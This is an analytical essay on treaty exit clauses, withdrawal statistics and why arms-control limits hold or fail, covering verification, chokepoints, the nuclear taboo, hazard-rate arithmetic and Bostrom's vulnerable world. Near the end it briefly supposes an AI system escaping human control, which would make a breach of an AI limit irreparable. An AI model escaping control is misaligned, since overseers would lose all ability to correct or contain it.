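Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building Danube dams, although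 communism had since collapsed in both countries. A new rival or a cheaper technology would therefore rarely be enough, and governments that want to leave nearly always use an exit clause.

### Reasons, notice and end dates

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere introduced this formula, and later treaties also required the party to state what the events were. Helfer points out that the withdrawing state alone judges whether the events qualify. Outside arms control, few treaties require any reason, and a typical withdrawal notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs.

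| Treaty | Term | Notice | Reasons required | Exits by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until someone gave notice | 2 years | None | Japan, ending it for all |
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | No end date | No exit clause | Not stated | None |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Unlimited | 3 months | Extraordinary events, but no statement of them | None |
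| NPT (1968) | 25 years; unlimited since 1995 | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events | North Korea (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events | None |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events | United States, ending it |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | 5 years, renewed automatically | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events; none to refuse renewal | None |
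| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events | United States, ending it |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | 1 year, after four years under the limits | None | None |
| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by 5 at a time | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events | None; expired 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | 90 days | Statement of extraordinary events | None |
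| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Unlimited | 6 months | Statement of extraordinary events | Not yet in force |
| Oviedo Convention (1997) | Unlimited | About 3 months | None | None known |
| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Unlimited | 6 months, longer in war | Full explanation | Five states |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Unlimited | 6 months, longer in war | Full explanation | Lithuania |
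| New START (2010) | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events | None; expired 2026 |

A notice period is useful if it gives the other parties time to respond. Battleships took three years or more to build, so two years' notice under the naval treaty gave rivals a chance to plan their own before any new Japanese ship could sail. The three months' notice under the NPT is much less useful, because a state that already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent might be able to finish enriching it for a bomb within weeks.

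Some treaties with end dates continue if the parties do nothing, while others expire. The 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests renews automatically every five years unless one side objects at least six months before, and it has done so seven times since 1990. New START could outlast its first ten years only if both governments agreed to extend it. Automatic renewal favours a government that wants to keep a limit, because its opponents have to act to end it.

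Like the mine ban, the cluster munitions treaty delays withdrawal by a state at war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, contain an older version of this rule. A state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict stays bound until there is peace and the people the conventions protect have gone home. This keeps prisoners from losing their protection when they most need it.

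The wording of exit clauses cannot explain much about which treaties lasted. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, which are still in force, have almost the same exit clause as the ABM and INF treaties. The NPT survived North Korea's exit because it had nearly 190 other parties, whereas the two missile treaties each ended when the United States withdrew.

### How many exits?

Helfer and, later, Averell Schmidt both counted exits from multilateral treaties, which have three or more parties. The figures in Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* imply a much lower exit rate than Helfer's do.

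| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1945–2010 |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| All withdrawals | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Withdrawals per 100 ratifications | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Unilateral exits | Not separated | 572 |
| Unilateral exits per 100 ratifications | Not separated | 0.8 |

The totals for all withdrawals are close, even though Schmidt covers six more years. Helfer drew on several archives besides the UN's, such as the International Labour Organization's, and included treaties dating back to 1900. The ratification totals differ more. Schmidt's broad definition of ratification covers several other ways of becoming bound, such as a new state taking over its predecessor's treaties.

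Most of the withdrawals in Schmidt's data involved no dispute. States sometimes end a treaty together, as Warsaw Pact members did in 1991, or replace it with a newer one. A government that ratifies the International Labour Organization's 1973 convention on child labour may automatically leave as many as nine older agreements. Schmidt excludes such cases and counts an exit as unilateral only if other states remained bound. That leaves 572 unilateral exits from 222 of the 2,579 treaties in the data.

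Only nine of the 222 first exits were from security treaties, a category that includes agreements on terrorism and drugs as well as weapons. The data contain 244 security treaties, so states left roughly one in 27, compared with about one in nine economic treaties and one in five human rights treaties. The data omit the American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties, because Schmidt left out bilateral treaties, and the exits from the mine ban, because they came after 2010.

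### Why few exits do not mean good compliance

A low rate of exit does not show that states are complying, because a state can break a treaty without leaving it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention but never left it, and Syria stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention while its forces used chlorine and sarin. Schmidt's data do not distinguish states that quietly stop complying from states that keep their promises.

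Cheating in secret can be more attractive than leaving, because a state that withdraws announces its intentions and gives up its seat at meetings. A secret violator keeps its seat and its reputation as long as nobody finds out. Helfer argues that open withdrawal therefore shows a certain respect for the law. Withdrawal also protects the state from penalties under the treaty for what it does afterwards, but not for earlier violations.

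The figures also omit threats to leave, even those that win concessions. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, got the changes it wanted and withdrew the notice. Iran has not left the NPT, but the possibility that it will affects how other governments deal with it. Exit counts also miss states that stayed in a treaty and cheated.

### Who leaves, and do others follow?

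Research on what predicts exit mostly concerns international organisations, which often have budgets and staff that arms treaties lack. Across about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945, states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences differed from those of other members and when other members had already left. Nationalism was not the main factor. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, adds that democracies leave more often than autocracies. One possible reason is that autocracies find it easier to stay and ignore the rules.

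Schmidt also treats one state's exit as making others more likely, and finds an average of between two and three unilateral exits among treaties that had any. But exits can also cluster because they have a common cause. The five states that left the mine ban all feared Russia, and would probably have left at about that time even if none had gone first. Helfer found that older treaties were more likely to have had a member leave. States had left 14 per cent of treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, compared with 3.5 per cent of all those concluded from 1945 to 2004. Some of the older treaties were out of date, and states had also had more years in which to leave them.

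A state that leaves a treaty loses some cooperation from the remaining members, but the loss is modest. Schmidt compared how often a treaty's members and similar non-members joined other agreements with the departing state, before and after it left. In the seven years from the exit, members joined 7.9 per cent fewer than the comparison would predict. For an average treaty with 25 members, that is 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. Non-members did not measurably change their behaviour. A general reputation for unreliability should have deterred them too, so the loss seems to come from damaged relations with the remaining members.

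Many states that leave organisations want changes rather than a permanent break. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, examine 488 exits since 1914 and find that departures are often strategic and temporary. They also count suspensions and expulsions as exits, according to an account of their book in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026). This is probably part of the reason their total is higher than the 200 withdrawals. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that a single departure more often leads to an organisation's reform than to its end.

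An institution is at greater risk when its strongest member leaves. Heinkelmann-Wild counts 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020, including cases where the United States cut off all funding or refused to ratify a treaty it had signed. About 65 per cent of the institutions were resilient, meaning that their membership, their members' commitment and their activity held steady over the following years. The share was 80 per cent for organisations and 55 per cent for agreements. Institutions were more often resilient if they had other powerful members or strong monitoring and enforcement. They were about 29 percentage points less likely to be resilient if the United States was essential to the problem they addressed or was undermining them.

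That last finding is a bad sign for nuclear agreements, since no other state can commit to limits on the American arsenal. The data also end before the latest wave of departures. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation to which the United States belongs (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*), and the United States later announced that it would withdraw from dozens of them.

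### The argument over easy exits

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that a serious promise between states need not be permanent. In her view, when nobody can predict who will gain from an agreement in ten years' time, states may be able to keep a short promise but not a permanent one.

Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to support prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room for it. An end date let both groups accept the quotas for a few years. New agreements revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the last. States cooperated through these short agreements for more than two decades.

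Koremenos also studied a random sample of 234 agreements and found that negotiators set end dates more often when the future was uncertain. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 70 per cent of the sample allowed withdrawal and 19 per cent had escape clauses, which let states temporarily suspend particular duties. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. This is good evidence that governments want flexibility, but it does not show that they comply better with flexible agreements.

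The case against easy exit is that states will leave whenever a treaty becomes inconvenient. Helfer adds that states expecting their partners to leave have less reason to spend money on complying. If a limit has an end date, its opponents also know when to lobby, and they only need to prevent a renewal. But Congress keeps renewing its yearly budget clause against embryo editing, so a limit with an end date can last if few people gain from letting it lapse.

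The earlier model gives a rough idea of when an end date becomes dangerous. Suppose that in a treaty's last year a state expects renewal with probability q, and that both sides would then keep the limit for good. Without renewal, or if the state cheats now, both will cross the line from next year. Restraint pays if

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R.

The left side is what the state expects to lose by spoiling the renewal, and the right side is its gain from one year of cheating. With the base-case payoffs (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1), the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − d)/d. A patient state with d = 0.9 will not cheat if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance of renewal, but one with d = 0.6 needs a 67 per cent chance. Doubts about renewal can therefore lead a state to cheat before the limit expires.

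A longer notice period might be a good compromise. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. States may accept having to give longer notice themselves because it protects them from others leaving suddenly. But few of the agreements had such long periods, and the finding may not apply to weapons treaties, because giving up a weapon is riskier than restricting a fishing fleet.

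None of these studies can settle whether easy exit makes arms limits more or less durable. Negotiators choose exit clauses deliberately, and if they put the loosest ones in the treaties they trust least, those treaties will fail more often even if the clauses do no harm. The exit clauses in modern arms treaties are also so similar that they leave little to compare, and nine first exits from security treaties in 65 years are too few for reliable statistics. A fair test would need similar weapons treaties with different exit rules, and a way to count the states that stayed in and cheated.

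## Competing explanations of why some lines held

Treaties with almost identical exit clauses have lasted for very different lengths of time, so other factors must explain most of the difference. There are six common explanations of why a limit held: the technology was of little use, violations were easy to see, every violator needed a scarce input, violating the limit became morally unthinkable, powerful states punished violators, or a substitute made the technology unnecessary. Several can be true of the same treaty, but they predict different outcomes when a technology becomes cheaper or better.

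### Weapons that few armies wanted

The simplest explanation is that states give up weapons they do not need. The best example is the American decision to renounce germ weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. Scharre and Lamberth report that two legal scholars who studied past attempts at arms control, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, agreed that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether limits succeed. Nuclear-armed states have given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful.

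Battleships are the worst case for the explanation that limits hold when states don't much want the weapon. Every major navy wanted battleships in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty capped them, and three of the treaty's five parties started new ones within a year after it expired. The explanation works better for bans than for caps, because a cap lets each side keep the weapon and much of its relative strength.

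The explanation based on usefulness can also become circular, if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that armies gave it up. Military judgements made beforehand are better evidence. The Latvian, Estonian and Finnish forces had each seen no pressing need for anti-personnel mines, yet fear of Russia later led their governments to leave the mine ban. If usefulness decides whether a line holds, the line should fail when the gain from crossing it rises, starting with the states that gain most, and that gain can rise without any technical advance.

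### What inspectors see besides cheating

Arms races are wasteful, since two rivals could in principle agree to the same balance of forces at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to such agreements is that inspectors checking for cheating would also see other things a state wants to keep secret. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere.

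In one model of arms control, a state might arm in secret while a rival watches it. The chance that the rival notices an attempt to arm in a given period must be high enough to deter cheating. That threshold is higher if arming would be quick or would greatly change the balance of power, so a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer checking than a limit of one hundred. But inspections that make detection more likely can also show the rival where to strike or how weak the other state is. If the chance of detection rises above some upper limit, the rival would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

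If spies and satellites alone raise p to L, the two states can agree without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspectors, and an agreement is possible only if L ≤ H. Suppose L is 60 per cent, and spies and satellites raise p only to 30 per cent. If H is 80 per cent, inspections that raise p to 70 per cent would make an agreement possible. If H is 50 per cent, no agreement can work, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

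The model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. With perfect monitoring, a rival would learn of any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would be militarily worse off, and both would save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that concealed the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore could not prove it had disarmed without endangering the regime, and American officials took its obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without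 this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime, the 2003 war would not have happened. That is probably too confident, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied everyone who wanted Saddam gone.

The trade-off also helps explain why governments between the world wars limited battleships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspections, because a country could quickly send conscripts and commercial aircraft to war. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have shown France how little Britain had in its stores.

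Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger that inspections will reveal military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time for what became the INF Treaty, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union later settled on narrower inspections, including access to a missile factory. Inspectors there could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

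Coe and Vaynman mainly explain why states reach agreements, but the trade-off can also undo one already in force. For example, Putin objected to American inspectors when he suspended New START. In the model's terms, the war in Ukraine had lowered H. Putin had other reasons to pressure Washington, but inspections that seemed safe in 2011 may well have looked more dangerous by the time he suspended the treaty.

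### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some limits fail. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about many other military and commercial drones, whereas an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks.

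| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear materials) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

The researchers who proposed this theory tested it on 24 technologies. They divided some into periods because the technology's characteristics changed, which made 29 episodes in all. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The coverage is impressive, but the researchers did the classifying themselves, and it often required judgement.

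The two characteristics can change as a technology develops. In 1962 American intelligence could find the main Soviet space-launch sites, but missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. Negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in the mid-1960s because the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 Soviet missiles stood in silos while larger space rockets still used well-known launch sites, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972.

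Coe and Vaynman attribute the same agreement more to better satellites. Both changes probably mattered, but they have different implications for future agreements, because better cameras cannot help much if the forbidden and permitted versions of a technology look the same.

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites had narrow, recognisable purposes, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up inspections there. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses relied on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would be needed but could reveal too much.

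The theory explains less about the two bans on chemical and biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same way, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals among the technologies that states can inspect. A likelier reason for the difference is that biological stockpiles are much easier to hide.

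They expect attempts to control artificial intelligence to face insurmountable problems, because military and civilian systems look alike and have so many uses. Their data, however, leave out components such as microprocessors, which inspectors would count under a compute cap. The theory is therefore a reason to doubt limits on military AI software, but its evidence does not test whether governments could limit AI chips.

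### Agreements without inspectors

Many arms control agreements lack the independent inspection found in famous nuclear treaties. Wan and colleagues classified 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provided. Some had independent verification, while others relied on states' own reports or only let states consult one another. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two, including New START, in the 2010s.

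These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and need checking. A minor border agreement counts as much as the NPT in them. An agreement without oversight provisions may still cover weapons that rivals can monitor on their own. The figures also don't show whether inspected agreements lasted longer.

Wan and colleagues think that independent verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman uses about 225 agreements since 1713 to propose almost the opposite, that doubt about an opponent's intentions makes agreements more likely. A government certain that its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If a new leader or unrest at home makes the rival harder to read, an agreement with strong inspections may be worth the risk. A government that trusted its rival may have needed no formal agreement, but new doubts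 can persuade it to sign one that requires only light reporting.

The INF Treaty fits her account, because American officials were still arguing about Soviet intentions three months before the signing. The burst of agreements with inspections in the 1990s doesn't favor either view, because the end of the Soviet Union increased both trust and uncertainty.

Detection must also lead to consequences if it is to deter violations. Syria is the strongest counterexample to the view that visibility keeps states compliant, because its chlorine attacks continued long after inspectors had exposed them. If visibility matters, limits should weaken as equipment becomes smaller or more like civilian equipment, as happened with centrifuges, and strengthen as sensors improve.

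### Scarce inputs and substitutes

The chokepoint explanation fits nuclear weapons best, since every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. It is weakest for biological weapons, because most states appear to have kept the ban on them even though a laboratory can multiply germs from a tiny sample. A chokepoint can make a violation slow and expensive, but states that don't face one may still have other reasons to hold back.

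If this explanation is right, limits should erode gradually as the scarce input becomes easier to make or hide, or available from more suppliers. Restrictions can speed this up, as American export controls may be doing for chipmaking in China.

States and companies have less reason to break a limit when they have a good substitute for the restricted technology. CFCs are the strongest example, because companies could sell other chemicals for nearly every use. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is another. Scharre and Lamberth note that the ban still allows armies to use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy only temporarily but have much the same effect in battle. Crootof likewise found that states resist banning a weapon that is their only way to achieve a goal.

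The INF Treaty dispute over Russia's ground-launched missile shows that a substitute may not be enough to make a limit hold. Ships and aircraft could lawfully carry missiles of the same range, but they lacked some advantages of mobile land launchers, which were hard to find from above. A limit should grow stronger as substitutes become cheaper, and weaker if they become scarce, as the return of CFC-11 in China showed.

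### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although senior American officials in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary ones. Fear of retaliation explains why nuclear powers have not used them against one another, but not why the United States did not use them in Vietnam. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a prohibition so strong that breaking it becomes unthinkable. In Schwartz's (2024) summary of her argument, leaders' own consciences, public opinion at home and opinion abroad can restrain nuclear use.

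Survey experiments have found little sign of an absolute taboo among the public. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino randomly assigned Americans to different versions of a scenario. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective, relatively few preferred the nuclear one. Farley (2011), in *Where is the Nuclear Taboo?*, reports that a small majority preferred the nuclear strike when it had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance.

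For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 about killing civilians in war. YouGov ran the survey, which had 620 respondents according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, losing about 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. Just over 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered a nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 civilians or two million, as The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports.

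People can back a president's decision without wanting it. According to War on the Rocks, respondents preferred the ground invasion to a strike that would kill two million people, but not to one that would kill 100,000. This suggests they were somewhat reluctant to kill on an enormous scale, but by no means unwilling to consider it.

Schwartz ran three similar experiments in the United States and one in India, varying which country used the nuclear weapon. Respondents approved of a strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their own country. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (2024), he reports that 37 to 54 per cent supported nuclear use by foreign countries. But the experiments were a hard test of restraint, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons and the scenarios emphasised the benefits of striking.

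One defence of Tannenwald is that leaders hold the taboo and that they, rather than survey respondents, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *MAD and Taboo*, which surveyed 320 current and former American security officials and 1,303 scholars, offers some support for this. Both groups were confident that the taboo restrains countries from striking first, although less so for some countries than others. However, these answers show only what officials believe about restraint, and those beliefs might prove wrong in a real war.

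Leaders also respond to the public. *Atomic Responsiveness* reports a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and American and British officials. Participants were more willing to endorse nuclear first use against an enemy without nuclear weapons when public support was high. Public support mattered less when they considered retaliation. A taboo held only by leaders may therefore be less secure than the reply implies.

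The historical evidence points to a norm weaker than a taboo. Richard Nixon said that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have caused an uproar at home and abroad that damaged American foreign policy. He had considered using them, so the option was not unthinkable, but the outrage he expected counted against it. Such restraint depends on how leaders expect others to react, so it would weaken if they came to trust Schwartz's finding that allied publics would be fairly tolerant.

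Norms against a weapon may still outlast a chokepoint, because a weapon does not become more acceptable merely by becoming cheaper. They are in danger when a government fears for its country's survival. Finland and Poland left the landmine ban despite the stigma once Russia seemed threatening enough, though using a nuclear weapon would be a far more serious step than leaving that ban.

### Enforcement by powerful states

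South Korea and Taiwan best support this explanation, since both ended sensitive nuclear work under American pressure. North Korea is the strongest counterexample, because it built a bomb despite sanctions and isolation. Powerful states also enforce limits selectively. The United States pressed nuclear suppliers to make an exception for India, and Russia protected Syria at the Security Council.

Some scholars argue that the superpowers created the NPT to preserve their advantage and pressed weaker states to join. Vaynman and Volpe answer that pressure alone does not explain why so many states accepted intrusive inspections. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. But the officials did not mention a wider military risk, and they recognised that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.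 Pressure thus worked partly because inspections were safe enough to accept.

If enforcement is why a line holds, the line should weaken when more countries can cross it than the enforcers can watch or punish. Enforcement also offers little protection when the enforcer wants to cross the line. For example, no other country could keep the United States in the ABM or INF treaties.

### The six explanations compared

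| Why the line held | Best case | Worst case | Prediction when capabilities change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology was of little use | American germ weapons | Battleships, which navies still wanted | Fails when crossing begins to pay, first among those who gain most |
| Violations were visible | Battleships and missile silos | Syria's attacks, which continued after exposure | Weakens as weapons shrink or resemble civilian goods; better sensors help |
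| A chokepoint existed | Uranium and plutonium | Germs, which most states have renounced without one | Weakens as the input becomes easier to make or hide |
| Crossing was unthinkable | No nuclear use in Vietnam | The withdrawals from the landmine ban | Holds despite lower prices, but may fail if a state fears for its survival |
| Powerful states enforced it | South Korea and Taiwan | North Korea | Fails when too many actors can cross, or the enforcer wants to |
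| A substitute existed | CFCs | Ground-launched missiles | Strengthens as substitutes improve; weakens if they become scarce |

### Did states agree only to the easy bans?

All six explanations face a selection problem. If governments sign only limits that require little sacrifice, a long record of compliance shows mainly that they chose easy promises, and we can't infer from it whether they would keep harder ones. Sceptics of arms control go further. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that cites the strategist Colin Gray's book *House of Cards*, doubts that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

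Vaynman and Volpe partly avoid this problem by including technologies that states never agreed to limit. But their data are much better evidence of whether governments could design an agreement than of whether it survived. To judge durability, we would need cases in which governments promised restraint and later had much more to lose by keeping that promise.

A limit can also reduce what people give up by following it. DuPont had opposed limits on CFCs before it saw a market for substitutes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a similar effect in nuclear power. New plants became cheaper with experience until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition raised costs. Fewer new plants also meant less learning about how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power remained uncompetitive in many places. A technology may therefore look unprofitable today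 because people restricted it decades ago.

AI Impacts, a research project, has also collected cases in which people held back from technologies that seemed very valuable. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three that it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the climate artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed experiments |
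| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition after accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

These estimates are rough, and AI Impacts acknowledges their main weakness, which is that it is unclear who could have collected the money. For example, faster vaccine trials might have benefited the world by trillions of dollars without earning a drug company much more. Any one company or government may therefore have had far less to gain than the total value.

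The climate case also shows how quickly informal restraint can weaken. Scientists had avoided research on cooling the planet until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Large-scale use has not followed, so restraint on deployment has lasted longer than restraint on research.

The same list includes about a dozen other possible cases, such as CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons, but AI Impacts has not investigated them. A list of cases where restraint succeeded cannot show how often it succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people pursued despite objections.

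Nobody appears to have counted how many bans survived once the technology became profitable, but treaty histories allow a rough count if military advantage is included as profit. Under at least ten treaties, at least one party came to gain more from doing what the treaty restricted. Four of these treaties have ended: the Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM and INF treaties, and New START. None of the four had more than five original parties. The other six are the NPT, the Montreal Protocol, the mine ban, the cluster munitions ban, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. All six have more than 100 parties and are still in force, but under each of them somebody with a strong reason to do what the treaty restricted either cheated or left.

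The Montreal Protocol had the best outcome of those six, because China closed the illegal CFC-11 factories soon after they were exposed. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, and Syria's cooperation improved only after its government fell.

This count is biased towards failures, because a rise in temptation is easiest to recognise after somebody has given in to it. Governments that were tempted but held back may have left no public record of it. Heritable genome editing does not belong in the count yet because it has no large market.

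## How long a line must hold, and how it can end

The four treaties that ended after temptation grew had been in force for between 13 and 31 years. The naval treaty lasted long enough to spare its members a decade of battleship building. But a similar lifespan would be far too short for limits on a technology that will be just as dangerous in a century, unless somebody finds a defence against it before the limits end.

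### How yearly risks add up

A limit's hazard rate, h, is the chance that it fails in a given year if it has held until then. If that chance never changes, the limit survives T years with probability

(1 − h)ᵀ.

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 61 per cent | 37 per cent |
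| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 8 per cent | Under 1 per cent |

A limit with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, its yearly risk must be no higher than about 0.2 per cent. If it needs to last only five years, a yearly risk of about 2 per cent gives the same 90 per cent chance.

Extra actors have the same effect as extra years. Suppose ten countries or companies each have a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a limit in any year, independently of one another. The chance that all ten keep to it for twenty years is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, the same as for one actor over 200 years. If one crisis would tempt them all, as fear of Russia led some states to leave the mine ban, breaches would cluster in time and long periods without one would be more likely.

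History gives only a rough estimate of h. The ten treaties that somebody came to have a strong reason to break have been in force for a combined total of about 310 years. Four have ended, or about 1.3 per cent a year, which would give a treaty a roughly even chance of lasting fifty years. But those four were small treaties that account for only 89 of those years. The six large ones have lasted a combined 220 years without legally ending, although somebody cheated on or left each one. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which treaties one counts and what one calls a failure.

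The constant rate is also only a convenient assumption. The rate can fall as governments get used to a limit and improve their monitoring, as they did with nuclear tests. If h starts at 2 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the limit has about an 82 per cent chance of never failing. Cheaper technology raises the rate. If h starts at only 0.5 per cent but grows by a tenth of its value each year, the limit has a 75 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and a 10 per cent chance of lasting forty.

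A long period without a breach is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but even if the risk of use had been 2 per cent every year, the chance of going that long without one would have been about one in five.

How much a single failure matters depends on the technology. The illegal CFC-11 factories operated for several years before China closed them, and the ozone layer went on recovering. If a limit that can be restored after a breach holds for an average of twenty years between breaches, and each breach takes seven years to find and stop, it is obeyed about three-quarters of the time. Faster detection would raise that share. But if somebody released a mirror bacterium and it spread, closing the laboratory would not contain it. A limit on such a technology should be judged by its chance of lasting as long as it is needed without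 any breach.

A breach of a limit on AI could be repairable or irreparable. If inspectors found a forbidden model slightly better than the public ones, they could delete it, provided nobody had copied it. But if a system had escaped human control, nobody could repair the breach.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb could be made from just a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have withheld the materials, and physicists would eventually have rediscovered how to make the bomb. He thinks it was luck that real nuclear bombs were hard to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

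Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, no state can reliably stop every dangerous individual, and nothing reliably settles the most serious disputes between states. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

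Bombs that were easy to make would be so dangerous because many people might use them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. If each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of acting in a given year, the chance of a year without an attack would be about one in 3,000. Persuading half of them not to attack would still leave attacks almost certain.

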